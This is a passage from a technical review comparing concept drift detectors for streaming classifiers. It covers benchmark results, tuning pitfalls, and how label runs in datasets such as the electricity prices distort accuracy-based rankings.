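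| | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| EWMA chart | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

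Marco Heyden, one of the paper's authors, designed ABCD (Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector), a newer method. It raised the fewest false alarms among the accurate detectors but took much longer to run. ADWIN is the only classic detector that competes with the leaders, and only on feature filtering and class prior drift. Even the best scores are low. SEED found 29% of the feature-filtering drifts and 93% of the permutations.

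The first and third kinds of change need not make the classifier worse, because dropping half of the inputs, or most of one class, can leave an easier problem. The scoring still counts an alarm as correct, since the distribution has changed. This favours ADWIN, which reacts to both falls and rises in errors, over DDM, which reacts only to rises. Iovine and colleagues argue instead that a detector should not raise an alarm when accuracy improves.

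Label swap has a related quirk. The electricity data have only two classes, so after the swap every example has the same label. A learner that adapts quickly will soon make almost no mistakes, and the only evidence of the drift is a short burst of errors. The paper's comparison of five learners used exactly this combination, and the F1 scores suggest that the burst was sometimes too short:

| | Adaptive random forest | Hoeffding tree | Naive Bayes | Online bagging | OzaBoost |
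|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| ADWIN | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| DDM | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| EWMA chart | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some detectors rank differently depending on the learner, although Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely the same for every learner. SEED's rank is stable, but Page-Hinkley ties for last when the learner is the forest and for second when it is OzaBoost, a boosted ensemble. HDDM_W has the highest score of any detector with the forest (0.62) but ranks eighth of twelve with naive Bayes (0.22).

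### What tuning changed

Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, more on abrupt drift than on gradual drift. The paper plots these gains without giving averages. SEED did not improve. STEPD ranks high largely because of tuning, so it will likely perform worse with its default settings.

Page-Hinkley and the EWMA chart did badly with and without tuning, which Cerqueira and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental limitations. The evidence for this is weak, because the settings searched were poor for both detectors. For Page-Hinkley, the search combined forgetting factors between 0.5 and 0.999 with thresholds between 30 and 2,000. With a factor of 0.9, the total can never exceed 10, so it can't reach any of the thresholds. For the same reason, 32 of the 42 combinations can never raise an alarm. The search also left out the default factor of 0.9999. CUSUM, which probably runs the textbook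 version of the test, scored much better on two of the four drift types.

For the EWMA chart, the search tried seven values of the weight λ but not 0.2, the only value for which Ross and colleagues published limits. Changing λ without recalculating the limit gives the chart an unknown ARL0. The tuned chart found at most 10% of drifts, so it must have raised very few alarms, unlike the chart that raised a false alarm every 375 examples in 2013.

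DDM's results show how tuning for F1 can go wrong. DDM found between 4% and 29% of the abrupt changes and between 69% and 89% of the gradual ones, although gradual drift is harder to detect. Its precision on gradual drift was 0.04 to 0.08. The windows for gradual drift cover about 11% of each stream on average, so a detector that raised alarms at a steady rate regardless of the data would have a precision of roughly 0.11. DDM's high recall therefore probably comes from settings that made it raise alarms all the time. RDDM did the same, with a recall of at least 0.99 on every type of gradual drift.

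### Sixteen streams, one kind of learner, default settings

Iovine and colleagues tried to remove the learner's influence before comparing detectors. They built a simple classifier, Sliding Heatmap, which divides the input space into a grid and predicts each cell's most common label over the last W examples. W examples after an abrupt drift, the classifier has completely forgotten the old concept, so they also set the acceptance window to W.

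They ran ten detectors with their default settings on 16 streams, some from INSECTS and some artificial, using nine combinations of window size and grid resolution. No detector was best on every measure:

- ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, along with CUSUM, SEED and the two HDDM versions.
- ADWIN, SEED and RDDM were more prone to false alarms.
- Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow, even when the researchers counted only the drifts that they found.
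- SEED's scores changed little between the nine learner settings, and DDM's changed more.

When the researchers ordered the streams by average M1, those with gradual drift mostly fell at the difficult end and those with abrupt drift at the easy end.

The EWMA chart missed so many drifts that the researchers had to leave it out of some rankings. They do not explain the misses, but one possible cause is the printed limit for an ARL0 of 400, which makes alarms impossible when the error rate is near 50%.

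Before the main experiment, the researchers showed why they wanted a standard learner. They ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift, using naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree and a Hoeffding adaptive tree, which replaces branches that have become inaccurate. The first three columns of numbers give the MTR:

| Learner | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM | DDM's examples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
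| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 | 23,130 |

DDM ranks first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. With naive Bayes, its ratio is the best only because its false alarms were so rare. The figures fit a stream with nine drifts, of which DDM found three and ADWIN found five. DDM's mean delay was 2,689 examples, compared with 518 for ADWIN.

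If the tree made very few errors, DDM's collapse may come from the false alarms that it raises after an error-free start.

### Calibrating the detectors to zero false alarms

Oda asked whether better settings would solve the problem of false alarms. The benchmark had four kinds of stream, each with 20,000 examples and ten runs. Two had a change in the rule at example 10,000 (SEA and STAGGER), one had a change only in the inputs, and one was stationary. The learner was a logistic classifier that kept learning. With default settings, the classic detectors gave these results:

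| | False alarms | Missed drifts | Delay when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 0.60 on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 0.65 | 0.05 | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 1.00 | not scored | not scored |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.13 | 0.05 | 90–690 |

The false-alarm figures appear to be shares of the 40 runs: 7 for ADWIN, 26 for DDM, all 40 for EDDM and 5 for Page-Hinkley. EDDM's result is expected because its statistic is noisy.

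Oda then adjusted each detector's sensitivity until it raised no false alarms on a set of stationary streams, and tested it on new streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley raised none only at the threshold that missed every SEA drift. ADWIN still missed 60% of the SEA drifts. These misses are partly explained by the small size of SEA's drifts. On this stream, a model that never adapted had an accuracy of 0.867, compared with 0.917 for one that retrained after each alarm.

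Even after calibration, all the detectors that monitor errors raised alarms on the stream where only the inputs changed. Cerqueira and colleagues would count such an alarm as a success, since feature filtering also changes only which inputs arrive.

Oda's own monitor, which compares windows of inputs and labels, had no false alarms and no misses in this benchmark, which Oda also designed. Its delays were 500 to 1,650 examples, and it was slower than the classic detectors on large changes. By Oda's calculation, zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true risk of up to 9% per run. Zero in ten runs would be compatible with about 31%, so a calibration on a few stationary streams may not hold on the next one. Oda saw this happen with WATCH, a newer monitor based on betting, which raised alarms on two of five new stationary streams at every threshold tried, up to 10,000.

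### Why DDM is cautious in one study and not in another

Iovine and colleagues call DDM conservative, but Oda found that it raised an alarm on 80% of stationary runs. Both can be right, because the studies differ in three ways that matter for DDM.

Stream length has the largest effect on the older figures. The 2013 study's MTFA of 1,905,660 for DDM corresponds to 53 false alarms in 100 runs of about a million examples each (101 million in total). DDM's false alarms come mostly soon after a start or a reset, so long runs make it look safer by this measure. If all 53 had come in the first 20,000 examples of their runs, an experiment that stopped there would have reported an MTFA of about 38,000 for the same behaviour. The share of runs with a false alarm would have been the same in both experiments, at most 53%.

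The learner also affects the results. In Iovine and colleagues' own comparison, DDM raised false alarms 170 times as often with a Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. Their main experiment used a classifier with a fixed memory, whose error rate should settle at a steady level, while Oda's logistic classifier kept learning from every example.

The scoring rules add to the difference. If DDM raises one early false alarm and then finds three drifts, Iovine and colleagues' rule gives it a false-alarm rate of 0.25, while Oda's rule counts the whole run as a failure. Iovine and colleagues also compare detectors with one another, so "conservative" means that DDM raised fewer false alarms than detectors such as SEED, RDDM and ADWIN.

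The more useful figure depends on the application. A company that launches a new model every week also starts a new DDM every week, so Oda's share of runs is the better guide to how many launches will begin with a false alarm. For one model that runs undisturbed for years, the MTFA from long streams is more relevant, although DDM's detection delay will be very long by then.

### What shuffled and artificial streams leave out

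Shuffling makes the examples nearly independent, as the detectors' formulas assume. It also removes seasons, bursts of errors and runs of similar labels, a loss of temporal structure that Cerqueira and colleagues name as a limitation of their benchmark. The effect on results is probably large. Prati and de Faria set the thresholds of their own detectors on shuffled versions of two real streams so that 5% of runs would contain a false alarm. When the same streams were in their original order, 68% to 99% of runs contained one. Setting the thresholds on the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the drifts that the researchers had added. A ranking from shuffled data therefore applies to independent errors and may change when errors are dependent.

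Each run in the benchmark of Cerqueira and colleagues has only one drift, so the results cannot show how a detector behaves when a second change follows soon after a reset, which is when Page-Hinkley is weakest. The benchmark also makes labels available immediately.

In artificial streams, the drift at the marked point may not affect the classifier at all. Komorniczak compared seven generators by training a naive Bayes classifier and measuring its accuracy around each drift. Accuracy dropped sharply on some generators but hardly changed on Sine and Agrawal. This may be because Komorniczak created the drifts by restarting the generator with a new random seed, which may produce new examples without changing the rule that labels them. By contrast, the SINE1 streams used by Pesaranghader and by Gama and colleagues reverse the labels at each drift, which should be easy to detect. Two studies can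 therefore use the same generator but test very different changes, and a detector that "misses" a drift in one of them may be right not to raise an alarm.

Results on artificial and real data also differed in the benchmark of Cerqueira and colleagues. On Agrawal, SEA and STAGGER streams, nearly every detector had a higher F1 on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, the reverse of the result on altered real data. ADWIN's F1 on SEA was 0.04 with abrupt drift and 0.54 with gradual drift. Cerqueira and colleagues do not comment on this. Longer windows for gradual drift would raise the scores, but the real datasets had them too.

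Recording real data under controlled conditions avoids shuffling and invented rules, but the change points mark when the conditions changed, and the classifier may not have become less accurate then. On one INSECTS-type stream with abrupt changes, Minato and colleagues found that the error rate fell at some of the marked points, and that neither of the detectors they compared caught the changes at a rate above its normal false-alarm rate.

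## Comparisons that score the classifier's accuracy

Researchers don't need known change points if they score the classifier instead of the alarms. They attach each detector to the same base learner, replace the learner at every alarm, and compare accuracy over the whole stream under prequential evaluation. The method works on any labelled stream and measures something users care about directly. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), by Albert Bifet, describes it as a common way to show the benefits of a new detector but argues that it is a bad way to do so.

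### The rankings by Santos, Barros and Gonçalves

Silas Santos and Roberto Barros both worked on three comparisons of detectors, so the three should not count as independent tests. The comparisons are *A comparative study on concept drift detectors* (Gonçalves, de Carvalho Santos and colleagues, 2014); *Avaliação criteriosa dos algoritmos de detecção de concept drifts* (Santos, 2015), a master's dissertation that Barros supervised at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil; and *A large-scale comparison of concept drift detectors* (Barros and Santos, 2018).

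For the dissertation, Santos paired seven detectors with naive Bayes: DDM, EDDM, ADWIN, ECDD (the EWMA chart), the paired classifier, STEPD, and DOF, which compares the labels of nearest neighbours in successive batches of data. They ran on 30 streams. Nine artificial generators each produced three streams, one with abrupt drift, one with fast gradual drift and one with slow gradual drift. The three real streams were the New South Wales electricity data, Forest Covertype and Poker Hand. A genetic algorithm tuned each detector by repeatedly combining and altering the settings that had given the highest accuracy.

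DDM was the most accurate, but its lead was statistically significant only over DOF and ECDD, not over ADWIN, EDDM, STEPD or the paired classifier. The test ranks the seven detectors by accuracy on each stream and compares their average ranks, so a lead of a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as a lead of ten points. If the test treats all 30 streams as separate results, two detectors' average ranks must differ by about 1.6 for the difference to be significant. EDDM was the fastest and used the least memory.

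Santos concludes that the more sensitive detectors, which raise more false alarms, gave better accuracy. This can happen because a false alarm may cause fewer errors than a late detection. Suppose that naive Bayes needs 100 examples to recover from a reset and its error rate is ten percentage points higher while it recovers. A false alarm then causes about ten extra errors. If a drift raises the error rate by 20 points, a detection delay of 50 examples also causes about ten. A detector that shortens its delay by several hundred examples can therefore raise a handful of false alarms and still improve accuracy.

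This has a limit, because a learner that restarts constantly never gets past the recovery stage. That may be why ECDD did badly, since it raises more false alarms than most detectors. The dissertation also repeats the 2012 paper's mistake of leaving out a square root, which causes many more false alarms. If the program contained the same mistake, the result is weak evidence about the method.

### Electricity prices come in runs

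On real streams, false alarms can raise a classifier's accuracy for a reason unrelated to drift. The clearest example is the electricity dataset, which researchers had used in over 70 experiments by December 2013.

Each half-hourly record is labelled "up" or "down", and prices usually move slowly enough for consecutive records to share a label. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, found that the more common label is followed by the same label 87% of the time, and the rarer one 83% of the time. Runs of the same label therefore average 7.7 and 5.9 records respectively, or three to four hours.

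The no-change classifier, which always repeats the last label, is then right 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 85% of the time. It would be right 51% of the time if the labels were independent.

*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) shows how a worthless drift detector can look good on the Electricity data. The detector raises an alarm at random, with probability ρ, after each example. Each alarm resets a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last reset. With ρ = 0, the classifier never resets, always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With ρ = 1, it resets after every example, so it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these values, accuracy rises with the number of random alarms.

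A stream whose labels always repeat with probabilities of 87% and 83% is stationary, but resetting after every example would still add about 27 points to the classifier's accuracy. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) prove in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* that when labels tend to repeat, a classifier that predicts the most common label approaches the no-change classifier as its training set shrinks to one example. A false alarm shrinks the training set, so it can raise accuracy even when there is no drift.

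They also collected 18 published accuracies on the electricity data, and only six beat the no-change classifier's 85.3%. The highest, DDM's 89.6%, is marked as coming from a subset of the data, and it matches DDM's 2004 result for the last day alone, which has only 48 records. EDDM's best published accuracy is 85.7%, which is 0.4 points above the no-change classifier, a rule that needs no training.

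In Žliobaitė's tests with the MOA software, naive Bayes reached 74.2% accuracy, a classifier with DDM 82.7% and one with EDDM 84.9%. If false alarms improve accuracy, we would expect EDDM to beat DDM, since it raises far more of them.

Published accuracies on this dataset are also hard to compare because Ross and colleagues used two input columns, while other studies have used five, six or eight.

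### Which streams have the problem

The no-change classifier performs poorly on some streams and is very hard to beat on others. The table compares it with always predicting the most common label, using figures from the two studies of temporal dependence described above.

| Stream | Always the commonest label | Repeat the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 58% | 85% |
| Forest Covertype | 49% | 95% |
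| KDD Cup network connections | 56–60% | 99% |
| Airlines | 55% | 58% |
| Ozone | 97% | 94–95% |

In Forest Covertype, the examples are neighbouring patches of land, which usually have the same kind of forest. Network attacks come in long bursts. Days with high ozone are so rare that predicting "normal" every time is more accurate than repeating the last label.

In *Pitfalls*, Bifet and colleagues propose a score called Kappa Plus, which measures a classifier against the no-change rule:

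κ+ = (a − a_last)/(1 − a_last),

where a is the classifier's accuracy and a_last is that of the no-change classifier. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that only matches the rule scores 0. With the MOA accuracies for the electricity data, the classifier with DDM scores −0.18 and the one with EDDM −0.03. Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of decision trees that uses ADWIN, reached 88.6% accuracy and scores 0.22.

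Classifiers can use the runs directly, but this has brought only modest gains. *Deferral Classification of Evolving Temporal Dependent Data Streams* (Mayo and Bifet, 2016) had naive Bayes repeat the last label whenever it was unsure. On the electricity data, this raised its Kappa Plus from −0.82 to −0.01, which is still no better than always repeating the last label. Žliobaitė and colleagues gave classifiers the previous label as an extra input, which greatly improved accuracy on the electricity and forest data, but only to about the level of the no-change classifier.

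All these figures assume that each label arrives before the next prediction, which is reasonable for half-hourly prices. De Almeida and colleagues point out that the assumption makes little sense for Forest Covertype, where nobody would survey one patch of land before the program classifies the next.

### Resets at random and on a schedule

Bifet's 2017 paper extends the argument from label-only rules to real classifiers. It shows that a fake detector, which detects nothing, can improve a classifier's accuracy. Bifet attributes this to temporal dependence in the data. According to de Almeida and colleagues, the fake detector signals drift at regular intervals, and it beat some of the leading detectors on the electricity and forest data. Bifet recommends against evaluating detectors by classifier accuracy alone.

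De Almeida and colleagues ran a similar test, resetting a Hoeffding tree with a fixed probability after each example. They tried several probabilities and kept the best one for each stream. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Stream | Tree alone | Random resets | DDM | Repeat the last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 79.20 | 83.23 | 85.41 | 85.33 |
| Forest Covertype | 80.31 | 86.94 | 87.35 | 95.06 |
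| Poker Hand | 76.06 | 78.45 | 72.74 | 74.54 |
| Nebraska weather | 73.43 | 73.43 | 73.64 | 68.02 |
| Airlines | 65.08 | 65.08 | 65.28 | 58.05 |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 86.18 | 94.68 | 99.60 | 62.00 |
| Moving hyperplane (artificial) | 87.06 | 87.06 | 91.76 | 49.93 |

Random resets achieved about two-thirds of DDM's gain over the plain tree on the electricity data and nearly all of it on Forest Covertype. The best reset probability was zero for the weather, airline and hyperplane streams, so the random-reset column repeats the plain tree's accuracy there. DDM added only 0.2 points on the weather and airline data, but it was worth using on the two artificial streams, where the drift is real and the last label is a poor predictor of the next.

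The comparison is slightly unfair to DDM, because the researchers chose the reset probability after seeing the results on the same stream. Random resets are still a sensible minimum standard, since there is no evidence that a detector's timing is good if it cannot beat them.

They repeated the test with Leveraging Bagging, replacing ADWIN with random resets at the same probabilities. On the electricity data, the version with random resets was slightly more accurate (89.96% against 89.80%). On the weather and airline data, the version without ADWIN made no resets and still beat the version with it. ADWIN's timing improved accuracy on Poker Hand (87.60% against 79.61%), Forest Covertype (91.70% against 87.88%) and the hyperplane stream (93.28% against 89.23%).

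A stream can't be used to tell which detector is best at finding changes if its concepts last four hours and resets on a fixed schedule handle them. This is true even if a run of equal labels counts as a short-lived concept, which would make frequent resets a proper response to drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) gives some support to counting runs this way, because it shows that drift always implies temporal dependence. If the current concept is unknown, each example gives a clue to it and so to the next example. Drift and dependence therefore can't be fully separated.

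### Detectors against forests and timetables

*The Window Dilemma* (2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind, on 11 real streams with between 1,600 and 581,012 examples. The researchers paired naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree with DDM, ADWIN and two detectors that need no labels, D3 and IBDD. D3 came in two variants. The learner started from scratch at every alarm. They compared these pairs with several alternatives:

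- the same learners with no resets, or with a reset on a fixed timetable (every 60 examples on most streams)
- the adaptive random forest, in which each tree has a drift detector, and the Aggregated Mondrian Forest, which learns from every example and has no detector
- ordinary random forests that retrain at fixed intervals, either on all the data so far or only on the examples since the last retraining.

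Every method used its default settings. The table gives accuracy in percent for three streams, the simple average over all 11, and the median rank among the 22 methods (lower is better).

| | Electricity | INSECTS, abrupt | INSECTS, incremental | Average, 11 streams | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes alone | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 58.1 | 17 |
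| Naive Bayes, DDM | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 82.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 16 |
| Naive Bayes, timetable | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 64.6 | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree alone | 80.2 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 86.1 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 9 |
| Hoeffding tree, ADWIN | 83.9 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 68.9 | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, timetable | 86.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 65.0 | 13 |
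| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 71.4 | 58.7 | 79.9 | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | 85.0 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 80.4 | 3 |
| Random forest, recent data | 81.9 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 76.8 | 4 |
| Random forest, all data | 78.2 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 78.4 | 3 |

Adding DDM or ADWIN to a Hoeffding tree raised average accuracy by two or three points, with a one-point difference between the two detectors. Replacing the tree with any kind of forest raised it by ten points or more. The researchers conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift. The best detector was the variant of D3 that uses a Hoeffding tree to tell old inputs from new ones, although it receives no labels.

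When the two online forests received their training examples in batches, as the ordinary forests did, the adaptive random forest's average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.5%, below both ordinary forests. Part of its earlier advantage had come from learning each label immediately.

In the electricity column, naive Bayes did better with scheduled resets than with either detector, as Bifet found. But in the INSECTS columns, both detectors beat scheduled resets by 7 to 21 points and learners that never reset by 4 to 10 points. In those streams, the last label barely helps predict the next one, and the temperature changed at known times. So the timing of a reset does matter on streams that drift and whose labels don't come in runs.

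The ordinary forest trained on all the data beat the one trained on recent data on eight of the 11 streams. The exceptions were the two INSECTS streams and the electricity data. Old examples were still useful on the other eight, which suggests that a detector that makes the learner discard them has little to offer there.

The study also doesn't pair a detector with an ordinary random forest, so it can't show whether a forest retrained after alarms would beat one retrained on a schedule.

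### Is drift detection ill-posed?

*The Window Dilemma* goes further and argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, in four steps:

1. A detector never observes the distribution at two moments. It compares two sets of past examples, and the result depends on where it divides them. Suppose that the average of some quantity climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the record in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by 5, half of the true change.
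2. Real streams seldom have records of when drift occurred, so nobody can check whether an alarm was right.
3. Higher accuracy does not fill this gap. A detector that fires often retrains the classifier on recent data, which can help for other reasons.
4. An alarm indicates only that something changed. It does not indicate what changed or whether it matters.

The third step is sound, and it weakens every ranking in this section, including Santos's. The first step applies to any method that learns from past data, as the paper acknowledges. Retraining a forest on the last 500 examples also relies on a guess about where the current concept began.

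For detectors that monitor errors, the second step is too strong. They test only whether this classifier now errs more often than before, not whether the distribution has changed. People can check the result by running the old classifier beside its replacement for a while after the alarm. If the old classifier's error rate used to be 10% and stays at 20% over the next thousand labels, the alarm was right, whatever the cause. This check requires labels and some extra computation, but no record of the drift. It doesn't identify the cause, so the fourth step still holds.

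The paper argues that detectors are currently used for the wrong purpose, not that they are pointless. It favors methods that describe where and how a stream is changing.

Detectors can also save computation and labeling, which a comparison of accuracy leaves out. On the electricity data, the forest that uses all past data retrains every 50 examples, or about 906 times. Counting repeats, it trains on 20.5 million examples, about 450 times the length of the stream. Neri (2021), in *Domain Specific Concept Drift Detectors for Predicting Financial Time Series*, found that detectors usually cut running time compared with continuous learning, and that they need a fraction of the computation that even a basic learner uses to train and predict. Where people have to label the training data, retraining less often also means paying for fewer labels.

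The other use of a drift detector is to alert people, such as a plant's engineers when a sensor breaks. A forest that retrains on a timetable cannot alert them, even if its accuracy recovers.
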